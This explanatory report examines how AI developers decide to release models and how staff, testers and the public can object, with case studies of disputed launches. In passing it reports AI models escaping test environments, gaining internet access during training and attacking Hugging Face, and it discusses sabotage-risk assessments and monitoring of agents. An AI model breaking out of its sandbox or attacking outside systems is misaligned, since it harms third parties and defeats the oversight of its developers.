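# Internal dissent and public feedback in AI release decisions

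## How does an AI company decide to release a model, and who can object?

A release decision is a company's choice to launch, limit, delay, withhold or withdraw an AI model or an update to one. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, largely make this choice themselves. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tests for and what it must have in place before releasing a model. Engineers, safety researchers, executives, outside testers and users may all have views on whether a model is ready, but few have a formal role in the decision.

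The law works mostly through these documents. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They often could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Their scores measure written commitments, which may differ from practice, and all three companies have published new documents since.

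### From training to withdrawal

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, staff keep the model in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no live internet access, because they cannot yet rely on it to behave. The people in a position to object are those who run the training and watch the monitors, and they can ask for a stop.

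In September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access through a misconfigured network setting, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such a rule would give objectors a document to contest much earlier than the launch papers.

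The next stage is internal deployment, when employees start using the model for practical work. IT之家 reports that at OpenAI the model can then reach the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. Many more staff now have first-hand experience of the model, so more people might object. The model can also do damage at this stage. OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing in July 2026, so an objection held until launch may come too late. Outsiders may know nothing about the model at this point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has publicly analysed.

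Safety tests run alongside this process and culminate before launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and record the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report then lists the protections against each way severe harm could occur and estimates the remaining risk. A model with "High" capability, one that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A "Critical" model, which opens a new kind of threat, also needs them during development. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, judging in *Path to Astra* that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

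Outside testers usually join at about this stage, sometimes earlier. Before GPT-4o launched in 2024, more than 100 external red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) had access to successive versions for several months, according to a company submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. An objection at this stage can still change the model, the safeguards or the terms of the launch.

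A company may then give a restricted group access to the model before releasing it generally. OpenAI considers restricted access a possible safeguard in itself, arguing that the people it admits will not use the model to cause severe harm. Limited access also helps objectors, who can oppose the wider launch without asking anyone to reverse a decision. After general release, they must argue for withdrawing something people already use. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, but a company can do this only while it controls the model. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

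These reviews also cover only some of the things people object to. The *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Someone who thinks a new version flatters its users, or handles distressed teenagers badly, has to raise that concern some other way.

### Who recommends, who decides and who hears afterwards

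At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reads the two reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025), the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, but the main text of the framework does not require the committee's consent before a launch.

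Changes in OpenAI's leadership and teams affect how much weight an objection carries. When Sandhini Agarwal chaired the SAG, a company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the group's leadership rotates in one-year terms. A critic may therefore have to win over a new chair each year. The SAG can also weigh only the evidence that other teams give it. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and passed the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

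The *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the older document for the details of who decides and calls it "the foundation" of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August the company announced that it wanted to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported, but it still applied the framework to Astra in September. The November post is worded more loosely, saying that the SAG and the board committee "may" review and oversee the company's determinations. That post covers more stages than the framework does, so the looser wording does not necessarily mean that the launch rule has lapsed.

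When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation, they legally required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). An objector who reaches the board can therefore argue that the directors must not use lost revenue as a reason to dismiss a safety or security concern.

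At Anthropic, the decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's policy. Under version 3.4 of that policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, internal experts draft a Risk Report, an assessment that the company publishes every three to six months, and collect comments on its weaknesses from colleagues. The two officers receive the report and the comments, then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The board receives the decision, the report and the internal comments only after this, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic who elect part of its board.

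A criticism that the two executives reject still reaches people above them, but only after the decision is made. The one exception is when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other developers already create. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report.

The timing of Risk Reports also limits what a critic can do with them. Anthropic writes them periodically rather than for each launch. When it deploys a significantly more capable model, it publishes a separate analysis, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions. Staff who comment on a Risk Report may therefore be commenting on models that customers already have.

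Google DeepMind's release process is the hardest of the three for outsiders to understand. The clearest public description is from 2025. When a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, according to Google DeepMind (2025), staff build up a set of safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining severe risks are acceptably low. "The appropriate corporate governance body" then reviews the safety case. ConductAtlas, a third-party summary from July 2026, treats that body's approval as a condition of general availability. The description doesn't say which person or committee this is, so an employee who disagreed would have to find out internally whom to address. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April and still the newest version the company listed in late July, added a section on governance. However, a commentary on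 it, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

### Four sources of feedback

Staff know the most about a model and learn it first. They have seen the failed tests, the deadlines and the earlier versions, and they can raise concerns while the model is still in training. But they also depend on the company for their pay and careers.

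Outside experts are people the company hires or admits to test a model or review a safety argument, along with officials from government agencies. They see what the company shows them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. The arrangement matters for dissent because worried insiders often tell outside experts where to look.

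Users see how a model behaves in ordinary life, at a scale no test can match, but mostly after launch. Much of what they contribute consists of ratings, complaints and habits of use rather than opinions about the release, and the company has to interpret it. OpenAI lists support tickets and reporting forms among the ways a safety incident may come to light.

The general public includes people who never use the product but may still bear its risks, such as the residents of a city whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reserves a step for the public in the release procedures described above, and the public mostly gets a report to read. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest to including them, stating that the company "may" seek input from experts and "other stakeholders".

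### Wrong releases and wrong holds

Whether any of this feedback improves decisions depends on what counts as a better decision. A company can release a model it should have held (a wrong release) or hold one it should have released (a wrong hold). Whether a decision was wrong depends on the evidence that the decision makers had, or could reasonably have obtained, at the time.

In a simple model, launching now is right if the benefit of not waiting, *B*, is greater than *p* × *H*, where *H* is the size of the harm if things go badly and *p* is the probability that they do. In a hypothetical case where *H* is 50 times *B*, the break-even probability is 2%, so launching would be a mistake if the evidence pointed to a 5% risk but the right choice if it pointed to 1%. Real cases are more complicated because the people who gain are often not the people who get hurt. Colleagues who disagree about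 a launch may well be disagreeing about *p*.

Holding back a model also has drawbacks, and the companies' policies reflect that. The SAG aims for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If that is right, some holds make the world less safe. But the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to launch, which is a good reason to require the board and the Trust to vote when a decision relies on it.

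Holding back more models does not by itself make a company's decisions better. A company that never released anything would make no wrong releases, but it would also withhold models that were fit to release. If a new channel for objections only makes executives more nervous, it prevents some wrong releases but delays more models that were fit to release. The channel helps if people tend to object to the models that should be held back, so that the errors it prevents would have done more harm than the errors it adds.

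Outcomes are a poor guide to whether this has happened. With the numbers above, 95 of every 100 launches at a 5% risk end without harm, though all 100 decisions to launch were wrong. If an observer thinks a launch was equally likely to be sound (1% risk) or unsound (5%) and it goes well, the observer should still put the chance that it was unsound at 49%. A disaster raises that figure to 83%, leaving a one-in-six chance that the decision was sound and the company was unlucky. So when executives overrule an objector and nothing bad follows, they have learned almost nothing about who was right.

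Justified holds are even harder to identify, because the harm they prevent never happens. OpenAI says it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a repaired version eventually launches and all goes well, that will not show whether the hold prevented an accident or there was nothing to prevent. Later tests of the held version would help, as would a rival's launch of a similar model, though no two models or sets of safeguards are quite alike. Lists of public cases also tend to miss objections that quietly worked, because failed launches make the news, while a company can keep a hold private or announce it when caution looks good.

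Reviewers can judge a release decision by the record the decision makers left before they knew the result, rather than by the result itself. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, which gives later readers specific claims to check. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, regardless of the results. It also looks back at some internal deployments between Risk Reports and asks whether they still "appear reasonable" in light of new information. Because this second review uses hindsight, it is fair only if the reviewers separate what the company knew at the time from what it learned later.

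## What formal channels for disagreement do AI companies have?

An objection can improve a release decision only if it reaches someone who can act on it. AI companies have four kinds of internal channel for this:

- Staff can comment on a draft safety assessment before executives approve it.
- They can file a noncompliance report, which alleges that the company is breaking its own safety policy.
- They can appeal to the board, over the heads of the executives.
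- The company can employ a standing critic, a person or team whose assigned job is to argue against its safety case, so that criticism doesn't depend on a volunteer.

The same concern can lead to very different results depending on the channel. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's monitoring software for AI agents misses anything they do through one tool. The company's safety assessment relies on that software to catch misbehaving agents, so she thinks the assessment understates the risk. A new model is due out in three weeks.

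### Commenting on a draft

Anthropic added internal critique of its risk assessments to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, the experts who draft a Risk Report must ask colleagues for feedback, especially about weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The engineer's comment that the draft relies on monitoring that doesn't cover the tool is this kind of feedback. The drafters may correct the report but don't have to. Her comment then goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

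The feedback accompanies the report, so the drafters can't hide a criticism by leaving it out of the text. But the two executives can reject it without giving a reason. The policy also doesn't specify which colleagues the drafters must ask or how long those colleagues have to reply, and it doesn't offer commenters anonymity. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the comments either. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and outsiders who read one see the company's conclusions but not the internal argument.

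More employees can react once the report is final. Anthropic gives the unredacted version to at least 200 of them and a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Before July 2026, its policy was to give all staff with regular clearance the full text. Anthropic restricted the full text because some information material to its risk assessment was too sensitive to share throughout a growing company. The restriction is a sensible security measure, but it makes some objections harder to write. For example, if details of the monitoring software are redacted, an engineer without the full text can read the conclusion but can't check the evidence for it.

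Those who see the full text can also compare it with the public version. Anthropic must commission an outside review if a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each make that judgment, and Anthropic expects employees to speak up if they think too much has been left out.

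### Launches between Risk Reports

Timing is a bigger problem for the engineer. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report only has to cover the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Customers could be using a model launched the day after that date for almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it.

The separate analysis that Anthropic publishes for a significantly more capable model doesn't fill this gap, because the policy sets out a comment round for Risk Reports but not for separate analyses. If Anthropic judges that the model is not significantly more capable, the policy doesn't require a separate analysis. The engineer can still talk to her manager or write to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant deployment decisions, but she has no draft to comment on and no guarantee that the board will see what she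 wrote.

A release can also become more dangerous through changes other than a more capable model, such as access to more tools or a weaker safeguard. Anthropic promises to track noteworthy changes to the safeguards it has described and to report them, generally in the next Risk Report. Staff who disagree with such a change may therefore wait months for a document they can formally criticise. The procedure also covers only severe risks, as does OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

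The slower schedule is defensible. Anthropic wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than the documents it publishes with each model. In 2024 it relaxed a three-month testing cycle after finding that the cycle led teams to favor frequent tests over better ones. A gap in monitoring probably affects several models, so one well-argued comment on a Risk Report could improve many later decisions, though it would do much less for a launch three weeks away.

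### Reporting a breach of the policy

To file a noncompliance report, the engineer needs to point to a commitment that the company has broken. Suppose the last Risk Report stated that the monitoring covers everything the agents do. Anthropic has promised to follow such descriptions or report where it departs from them, so an undisclosed gap could be a breach. If the Risk Report never claimed full coverage, she only has a disagreement about whether the monitoring is good enough.

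She can file under her name or anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. This choice matters because the officer approves deployments and interprets the policy, and so might investigate a complaint about their own decision. When a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

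Anthropic must then investigate promptly, document what it finds, and correct the problem if it confirms the breach. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. The procedure does not pause a launch during the investigation. With three weeks to go, the engineer has to hope that the investigators work fast, or that the person who receives her report can delay the release and chooses to.

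Anthropic first published the detailed rules for these reports in December 2025. AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing systems at AI companies, writes in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that staff filed anonymous reports through an outside tool called NAVEX. The reports went to Jared Kaplan, who was then the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) posted a revision that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option should help people like the engineer, who may not know whether her discovery counts as a violation.

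Breaches vary a lot in importance. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques could make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that the risk was low in this case.

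A release can also be a serious mistake without breaking any rules, and this has become more likely since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The earlier policy committed the company to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The current one separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. An employee who argues that a model falls short of the recommended standard is therefore not reporting noncompliance. GovAI's analysts defended this part of the rewrite, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. They may be right, but the change also removed one ground for staff complaints.

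Some current disputes are about the policies themselves. In November 2026, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones. Showing that the company missed a step in its procedure does little to help someone who wants training to stop altogether.

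### OpenAI's route through Compliance

The *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January, covers a wider range of objections. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in the launch process, insufficient safeguards and breaches of the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The engineer can therefore use this channel even if nobody has broken a rule. Interns and contractors can also use it.

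OpenAI prefers that she first raise the matter in her ordinary work, including in discussions about the launch. It argues that people need a lot of context to evaluate a safety concern. This is fair, since her immediate colleagues probably understand the monitoring software best. But she can go to the Compliance team at any time. She can also report it through the Integrity Line, a service that lets Compliance ask her questions without learning who she is. OpenAI (2026) says it introduced the line in April 2024.

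Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts to check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. If the people in charge of the launch don't know about the monitoring gap, Compliance may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. If they do know and have decided to go ahead, Compliance may conclude that the appropriate people were involved and take the concern no further. OpenAI tells staff that when a decision follows good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

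This makes the channel useful for preventing wrong releases when decision makers haven't heard something important, but much less useful when they have heard it and misjudged the probability of harm. The restriction has a good reason, since a company that reopened every contested decision would also delay many models that were fit to release. However, it means that the channel depends heavily on the experts whom Compliance consults. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns an investigator to a misconduct report. It makes no such promise for safety concerns, so the engineer's complaint could go to someone who helped approve the monitoring software.

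OpenAI also handles the two kinds of report differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It gathers documents, interviews those involved, and may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations. OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for that review, but Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over.

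OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, while it lists noncompliance with the *Preparedness Framework* as an example of a safety concern. How a breach is handled may therefore depend on whether it was intentional, which the person reporting it often won't know.

### Getting to the board

Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy nor OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy entitles an employee to take an objection to the board before a launch. At OpenAI, an employee's concern reaches the board if Compliance decides to send it. At Anthropic, comments on a Risk Report go to the board automatically, but after the executives have made their decision.

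In 2024, a group of current and former employees called for a verifiably anonymous way to raise issues with company boards and regulators, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. OpenAI replied that it already held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board, offered office hours with its leaders, and had an anonymous hotline. An engineer could use a question-and-answer session to alert directors to a technical flaw, but she would have to explain it in a few sentences, probably in front of the people she was criticising, and the directors would not have to decide anything afterwards.

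A late appeal can still have some effect. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. If the executives rejected the engineer's comment but the trustees found it convincing, the trustees could have outside experts examine the section on monitoring. Anthropic might already have launched the model by then, but it could still restrict or withdraw it.

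Three safety researchers appealed to OpenAI's board committee in October 2026, after the company dismissed them. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the committee and the Safety Advisory Group to protect open debate and collaboration with outside experts. They called well-defined internal procedures "an essential safety mechanism". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers dispute. Publishing the letter got them a public answer from the company, which an employee who writes privately to a director is not assured of.

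### Paying someone to disagree

All of these routes depend on the engineer noticing the gap and deciding to raise it. Anthropic has a standing team, Alignment Stress-Testing, that looks for such gaps, and the company has published one detailed example of the team's work.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published the report with a critical review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, two members of the stress-testing team. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a first-hand account of the exercise, the team had access to all the same information as the drafters, checked the facts and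 independently repeated much of the analysis. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, wrote an external review and also received an unredacted draft of the internal one (METR, 2025).

Both sets of reviewers accepted the conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. Over several rounds of revision, the drafters substantially changed their account of how a model might cause harm. The exercise also supported changes to Anthropic's training that were meant to make its models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues credit these changes to the drafting process and both reviews together, so it is unclear how much the internal team achieved alone.

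The drafters did not accept every criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they published anyway because the subject was urgent. The public can read the company's conclusion alongside its own staff's objections, which is very unusual. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, an outside commentary, calls the conclusion unsurprising and says the precedent is what matters.

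The pilot is good evidence that paid critics can improve a safety assessment, but much weaker evidence about whether they can stop a bad release. Customers were already using the models, and Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, as Anthropic (2025) noted on its first page, so the critics had no launch to delay. They also agreed with the main finding. The argument may have held up under their scrutiny, or they may share the drafters' assumptions because they work at the same company. A review in which the critics rejected the conclusion, and a record of what the executives did next, would show far more about the critics' influence.

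Anthropic continued the practice in 2026. When it launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it could no longer easily rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and it admitted that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage report for models of this kind. Anthropic gave the stress-testing team the passages it removed from the public version, and METR again received a draft of the team's review (METR, 2026). Such a review is more useful when test results are unclear. But Anthropic planned to publish this report shortly after the launch, and version 3.4 of its policy doesn't mention the team or require its review.

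If the engineer's company had such a team, the team could run its own tests of the monitoring software and describe the gap in a signed review, without her having to challenge her managers. The review would need to be finished before the launch to affect it. The pilot took more than two months to go from its cut-off for new evidence to the final text.

### The other companies

Outsiders can't trace the engineer's concern through most other developers, because they publish much less about their channels. In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments of their whistleblowing policies. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). That explanation is weak because OpenAI's policy also concerns its own personnel, and publishing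 it lets outsiders point out flaws before an employee has to rely on it.

AIWI's count did not include Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 and found that Microsoft mentioned a role similar to an executive risk officer but did not describe it in detail. The Anthropic policy that AIWI examined covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic told staff to report other misconduct under separate policies that it had not published.

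### Ratings and staff trust

Stelling and colleagues gave low scores for internal governance even to companies with otherwise detailed frameworks. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, though Anthropic received 75% and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each received 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check whether the company had handled an objection as promised.

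The researchers also calculated that a company would score 75% on governance if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies on each criterion. The median was 20%, and this gap was the widest in the four areas they studied. They suggest the gap may exist because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks are still under development. If so, better channels for dissent should be among the easier improvements to make.

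The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers in its AI Safety Index, examined what companies had made public about their whistleblowing policies. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) credits OpenAI with publishing its reporting routes, investigation process and protections. It credits Anthropic with identifying three main channels for safety concerns and giving further details in its answers to the institute's company survey.

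Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) separately assesses the quality of these policies, drawing on the companies' survey answers. The survey asks, for instance, whether staff can report credible safety concerns that violate no specific policy, and whether they can report pressure to suppress such concerns. These are the right questions, since an engineer with a safety concern may not be certain that anything was violated. Four companies said they protect people who report in good faith without that certainty. But the companies are describing their own policies, and they can easily promise protection that no one has tested yet.

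There is little good evidence on whether staff know about these channels or trust them. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy, though it is also campaigning to change those policies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan, a private agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% a fear of losing equity.

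The 82% figure needs caution. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so some of these people may have kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim. The "AI workers" may not work at the companies that build frontier models. People who stay silent in a meeting might still raise their concerns in a confidential report, so their silence is, if anything, a reason to have a confidential channel.

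The companies could provide better evidence themselves. AIWI wants them to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and how satisfied the reporters were. It says no AI company had regularly published such figures by December 2025. The number of reports would be hard to interpret alone, because a company that receives two a year may have few problems or staff who don't trust the channel.

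## What happened when staff objected to a release?

There are no published figures on staff reports, so the evidence comes from disputes that became public, usually because someone talked to a journalist or a lawsuit revealed internal messages. In most of these disputes the company released the product anyway. It held the product back in a few, though it is often hard to tell how much the objection influenced the decision.

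### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, which saw the messages, first reported the warning in September, in an article DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees say OpenAI added no security protocols.

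The staff objected to how OpenAI ran its tests and were not trying to stop a launch. Even so, the reason they were given for leaving the tests unchanged was the launch date.

The messages make it hard to dispute that the warning happened. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the two employees' account. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, has slowed some development and is strengthening security in research and testing. No one disputes the exchange in the comments the Times printed. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses to its readers.

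Judging the executives fairly requires knowing how specific the emails were and how long better monitoring would have taken, and neither is public. But the reply, as the Times describes it, was about the timetable and did not address whether the employees were right. If the executives thought the risk was low, they could have said so and given a reason that the employees could check.

OpenAI's own account partly supports the employees. In an August technical report, the company admitted that it had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One sign was an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack. It is uncertain whether better monitoring alone would have prevented the attack, because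 someone also needed the job of responding to alerts and the power to stop a test.

The warning also reached top executives who could act on it, so a more direct route to them would not have changed much. For the same reason, a formal report to Compliance might have led to the same answer, unless Compliance had referred the matter to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The two employees said that colleagues had also raised concerns for months, including about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly each time.

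Outside researchers described a similar reception. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chat logs on a compromised device. The report made little progress in the official programme until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly.

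These stories suggest that OpenAI handled security warnings badly whoever they came from, so the employees' low standing or lack of access probably wasn't the main problem. They also suggest that knowing the right person can matter more than using the right form, which puts junior employees with few contacts at a disadvantage.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults starting in December. According to the Wall Street Journal, a senior safety executive told colleagues that she opposed the plan. She thought OpenAI's measures against child-exploitation content were too weak and that the company could not reliably keep teenagers out of the adult product.

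OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of her objection (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO, a US radio station that summarised the Journal's report.

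Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who argue for stronger whistleblower law, present the dismissal as part of a pattern in which AI companies silence insiders, but they concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The timing is consistent with either retaliation or coincidence, and outsiders can't tell which without the personnel file. They can still assess her objection, because it was about how well a safeguard worked, which OpenAI could measure.

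The Journal reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Executives can test a claim that the age check doesn't work, whereas they could disagree indefinitely about whether erotica belongs in ChatGPT.

In October 2025, OpenAI had set up an outside council of experts on wellbeing and AI. The Journal reported that its members unanimously opposed adult mode when they discussed it with the company in January. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and, like the executive, that children would get access to adult mode. The council could only advise, and OpenAI continued with the plan.

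OpenAI first postponed adult mode from December to early 2026. In late March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The executive and the council had wanted this result, but OpenAI had other possible reasons for the decision: the age check was still unreliable, investors had doubts, and the company was cutting back on side projects to concentrate on its main products. The objections may have been decisive, or OpenAI may have dropped the product for commercial reasons. The executive had left more than two months before the report. Her colleagues could reasonably conclude that she had been right about the product and that saying so had hurt her career, though the second conclusion may be mistaken.

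### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's Bard chatbot is the earliest well-known case. In March 2023, two employees who reviewed AI products recommended against launching it because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported the following month that their group's director had removed the recommendation from their risk assessment and played down the dangers before passing the assessment on. She told the paper that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, since Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks to the assessment.

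Google launched Bard that month with a label calling it an experiment. It made plenty of factual errors, as its competitors did, but no major disaster followed. Whether the launch was wrong depends on how much weight one gives to ordinary misinformation. The procedure is easier to criticise, because the reviewers used the official route and someone rewrote what they had written before it reached the decision makers. Anthropic now requires internal comments to go to the decision makers along with the Risk Report, which guards against this.

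At Meta, the dispute was about companion chatbots, characters that users can befriend or flirt with. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. In the messages, child-safety staff warned in early 2024 about romantic and sexual conversations involving minors. The state alleges that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg still approved access for minors and rejected parental controls. Meta replied that the state had quoted selectively and that the documents show Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for younger users.

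In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that permitted "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta then removed the passages. It suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. A court filing by one side is partial evidence, but the messages date from before the scandal, so they record what staff thought at the time, without the hindsight that may affect anonymous interviews given after a disaster.

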